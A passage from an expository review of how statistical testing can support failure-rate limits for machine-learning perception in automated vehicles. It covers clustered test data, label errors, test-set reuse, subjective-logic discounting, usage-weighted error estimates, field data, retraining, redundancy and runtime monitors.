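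Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their main argument still valid, although faster computers had made long simulated tests practical. With millions of simulated trials, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the failure rate a test can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the budget.

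A test can often supply enough evidence to support a limit on perception errors. Oboril and colleagues allowed 5 severe errors per million hours, and 100 cars each driving ten hours a day could support that limit in about 20 months if no severe error occurred. The target in Werling and colleagues' example, 5 deaths per billion hours, would take the same fleet about 1,640 years without a death. This difference is a strong practical reason to derive limits on model errors, which a test can count.

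### What makes trials count for less

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes the integrity of evidence (its statistical precision) from its validity (whether it is complete and relevant). The table above covers only precision and assumes independent trials.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, 100 from each of 100 videos. Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between results from the same video. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. If the detector misses nobody, 10,000 independent frames would support a limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 3,300, but 198 support only about 1 in 67. Using 1,000 frames from each video would raise the equivalent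 number only to about 200, so the tester needs more videos, not longer ones. A test without a miss also gives no information about how strongly misses cluster, so the tester has to take the correlation from earlier tests or, more cautiously, count each video as one trial.

Label errors make a test less valid, and adding more images does not correct them. Suppose labellers overlook 1 person in 200, mostly people who are hard to see, and the detector misses 40% of those. The detector then misses 2 people in 1,000 without the test counting them, so it can score perfectly while missing twice as many people as the robot's limit allows. Conversely, if 1 label in 1,000 marks a lamp post as a person, a faultless detector will pass the 2,995-trial test only 5% of the time. Testers naturally recheck the labels when a detector appears to fail, but unless they also recheck a sample of its apparent successes,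 they will correct only the errors that count against it.

An unrepresentative sample can give a precise estimate of a failure rate that differs from the rate in service. Suppose a detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. If 1% of the test images show fog, the detector will miss about 2 people in 10,000 during the test. If 5% of the people it encounters in service are in fog, it will miss about 6 in 10,000.

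Reusing a test set gives developers extra chances to pass. If they try 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. The true figure is probably lower, because versions tested on the same set will share many errors. To allow for 20 attempts, developers can require 5,989 trials without a failure, only about twice the 2,995 needed for a single attempt. This calculation holds only if they learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Once they have looked at the missed images and adjusted the model to them, they need new test images.

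### How 98% becomes 95%

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to combine several such doubts in one estimate. They use *subjective logic*, which divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. Their example network recognises construction signs so that an automated car can hand control back to its driver. It recognised 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%.

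1. They turn the count into an opinion by adding 2 to the number of images, to represent ignorance before the test. Belief is 470/482, or 0.975, disbelief is 10/482, or 0.021, and the remaining 2/482, or 0.004, is uncertainty. This opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true recall. The middle 95% of it starts at about 96%, which a cautious engineer would use in place of 98%.
2. They measure *calibration*, which is how well the network's confidence matches its success. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the two, is 0.004, where 0 is perfect. They treat this as a reason to trust the recall figure at 99.5%, so they multiply belief and disbelief by 0.995 and move the rest to uncertainty. Uncertainty roughly doubles, to 0.009, as if the test had contained about 217 images instead of 480. The lower end falls to about 95%.
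3. They discount the result again for conditions that the data do not cover, using assumed values. With 99% of the conditions covered, the lower end is 91%, and with 90% covered it is 70%.

The 95% in the second step comes from Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary of the paper by the institute where both authors worked. The paper gives 94%. It labels its intervals as 95% intervals, but they contain 99% of the probability. The figures in the third step also come from these wider intervals.

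The first step is ordinary statistics. The second is hard to justify, because the network's confidence does not change how many signs it recognised. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but the count already includes the ten missed signs. The third step is easier to justify, because a test provides no direct evidence about conditions it leaves out. But the method treats those conditions as unknown when they may well be harder than the rest, and a gap in the data even raises the upper end of the interval to 100%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that someone still has to check how well these distributions reflect the real statistical uncertainty. The 95% is best read as a cautious judgement, so a safety case should not present it as a confidence bound.

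### Weighting failures by use

If fog is rarer in the test than on the road, a tester can correct the result by giving each failure in fog more weight. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea to very small regions of a classifier's input space. They multiply the chance of an error in each region by the chance that an input in service falls there, and add up the results:

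P(error) = Σ P(input in region *i*) · P(error in region *i*)

In their simplest example, each input is a point on a square and the model assigns it to one of two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate from the collected data how often inputs fall in each. Then they draw random points in every cell and count the model's errors.

| Measure | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.80% |
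| Average over all cells, equally weighted | 0.30% |
| Average weighted by expected use | 0.49% |

The weighted figure is higher than the unweighted one because the model makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where inputs are most common. A manufacturer that relied on the unweighted figure would underestimate the error rate by more than a third.

The gap between 0.49% and the test result of 1.80% is more worrying. Dong and colleagues take it as a sign that the model is robust, but if the test points represent actual use, as they assume their data do, the test result is already a direct estimate of the same error rate. One likely cause of the gap is that most cells contain no labelled data. For those cells, the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, so a cell that the model always gets wrong counts as free of errors. The method also gives an upper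 bound of 0.49% with 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate, because the bound accounts for sampling noise but not for doubts about the assumptions.

Photographs have too many possible regions to check each one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, use these to estimate how common the image is, and test a random selection of regions. The remaining difficulties they list include finding the correct label and learning the pattern of use from sparse data. Weighting broad conditions, such as fog or darkness, is cruder, but people can check the labels and the frequencies.

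### Evidence from the field

A manufacturer can collect much more data by running a model in *shadow mode*, in which it processes real camera images on the road but does not control the car. Its errors put nobody at risk, and the data reflect the real mix of conditions, though only for the cars and routes involved. The manufacturer still needs a way to determine the right answers, such as a better sensor or a person who labels a sample of the images.

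Adding up all such data gives a rate that mainly reflects the most common conditions, so *CUBICS* counts successes and failures separately for each situation, such as a rainy night. If the car estimates only an 80% probability of rain, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Subjective logic turns each count into an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and the method combines these estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

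The researchers first tried this in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles the estimates were close to the true rates, and were least certain for the rarest situations. This was an easy case because the program always knew which situation it was in. The researchers then used labelled images from BDD100K in place of field data and counted how many people a detector found.

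| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The combined estimate is also 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple total, so the 24,650 people in effect count as only about 1,150. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty is 15 to 25 times that of the simple total.

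Because so few people appear in fog, changing the starting assumption from pessimistic to optimistic moves the estimate there from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the figure for clear days hardly changes. The fog estimate is also sensitive to wrong weather labels, since a few easy daytime cases labelled as fog make the detector look noticeably better there. *CUBICS* treats each of the 22 people as an independent trial, although they may come from only a handful of images. The paper acknowledges that failures can cluster within a situation, for instance around dark clothing at night.

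Counting each situation separately still requires enough examples of the rare ones. To support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 for fog at dawn or dusk, a tester needs 2,995 people in those conditions. At the rate in this dataset, finding that many would mean recording about 3.4 million people in all. It is much cheaper to send cars out on foggy mornings and correct for the excess of fog afterwards.

### After retraining or a change in conditions

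Even when regulators let a manufacturer change a model without a new authorisation, someone has to decide how much evidence the old test results provide about the changed model. Littlewood and Strigini considered this question for repaired programs. Because a bad repair can do unlimited damage, confidence that the program is at least as reliable as before requires confidence that the repair introduced no new fault. They saw no way to gain that confidence except by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining is a harder case because it can change every parameter of a model at once.

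A manufacturer that stored the inputs can reproduce much of the evidence for a new version. Suppose the old detector caught all 29,956 people in a set of independent recordings. The new one can process the same recordings overnight, and if it also catches everyone, the same upper limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to its miss rate. The developers must not have trained it on those recordings, and each reuse reduces confidence in the result somewhat. A million accident-free kilometres without recordings are evidence only for the old version. Recordings are less useful when the model steers the car, because different steering would have led to different images.

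Comparing the two versions on new, unlabelled images can help too. When the new version fails, either the old one fails as well or the two give different answers, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the two detectors also agree on 29,956 new images, the new one misses at most 2 people in 10,000. Confidence in this bound is 90% instead of 95%, because either of the two estimates behind it could be wrong. Retrained models will usually disagree more often than that. To find out which version is better, people then need to label only the images on which the two differ.

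When conditions change and the model does not, the kind of change determines whether old test results still apply. If fog becomes more common but looks the same, the tester can keep the failure rate for fog and increase its weight. If scooters appear on the pavements or a lens slowly clouds over, the failure rate within each situation changes, and the old counts are no longer a reliable guide. Suppose a detector completes 30,000 trials without a miss and then starts to miss 1 person in 100. After 500 more trials and five misses, the failure rate calculated from all the trials is still only about 1 in 6,100. *CUBICS* has this weakness because it never discounts old observations.

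A system that reduces the weight of its past evidence by 1% a day detects changes sooner, but it can never hold more than 100 days' worth of data. If conditions may change faster, past evidence must be discounted faster, so field evidence can support only a less strict limit.

### Replacing trials with assumptions

Engineers have several ways to claim a lower failure rate than they can test directly. Each depends on an assumption that itself needs evidence.

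Redundancy is the best-known way to try to shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority, it will fail about three times in a trillion runs. This assumes that the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. A test can easily miss shared failures, as with the three sensors on the car that brakes for pedestrians, and looking for them takes about as long as testing the whole system.

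Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same inputs are difficult even for software versions developed separately. Suppose 1% of people wear dark clothing, and two detectors each miss 10% of them and nobody else. Each detector misses 1 person in 1,000, so if their misses were independent across everyone, both would miss the same person once in a million. If their misses are independent only among people in dark clothing, both miss 1 person in 10,000.

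A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs while the system operates. If a detector fails once in 1,000 trials and a monitor catches 99% of the failures, an uncaught failure occurs in only 1 in 100,000 trials. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches 99% of failures, engineers need to test it on 299 failures, and it must catch them all. The detector needs about 299,000 trials to produce 299 failures, which is almost exactly the number needed to test the 1 in 100,000 limit directly. The monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can provoke failures, for example with artificial fog, and even then they must assume that real failures are as easy to catch. A simple monitor, such as a limiter on steering force, avoids most of this work because engineers can verify it by ordinary methods, but it stops only the errors that a simple rule can recognise.

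Narrowing the operating domain does not change how many trials a given failure-rate limit requires, but it removes the conditions in which the model is most likely to fail and leaves fewer situations to test separately. It also assumes that the system detects when it leaves the domain. A car approved only for clear weather needs a fog detector with a limit on its own miss rate.

Evidence from earlier products can support a stronger belief before the test begins. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. That leaves about an 8% chance that it misses its target, even on the generous assumption that it resembles the old ones. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested using evidence that a program might contain no faults, such as a formal proof.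 This could help with a short piece of control code, but would hardly help with a pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to make mistakes.

The remaining option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection to reach a lower risk. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a rate of one failure in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest a less strict requirement for the early part of a system's life, but they treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. The first users would then face an unmeasured risk, as could later users after each major retraining.
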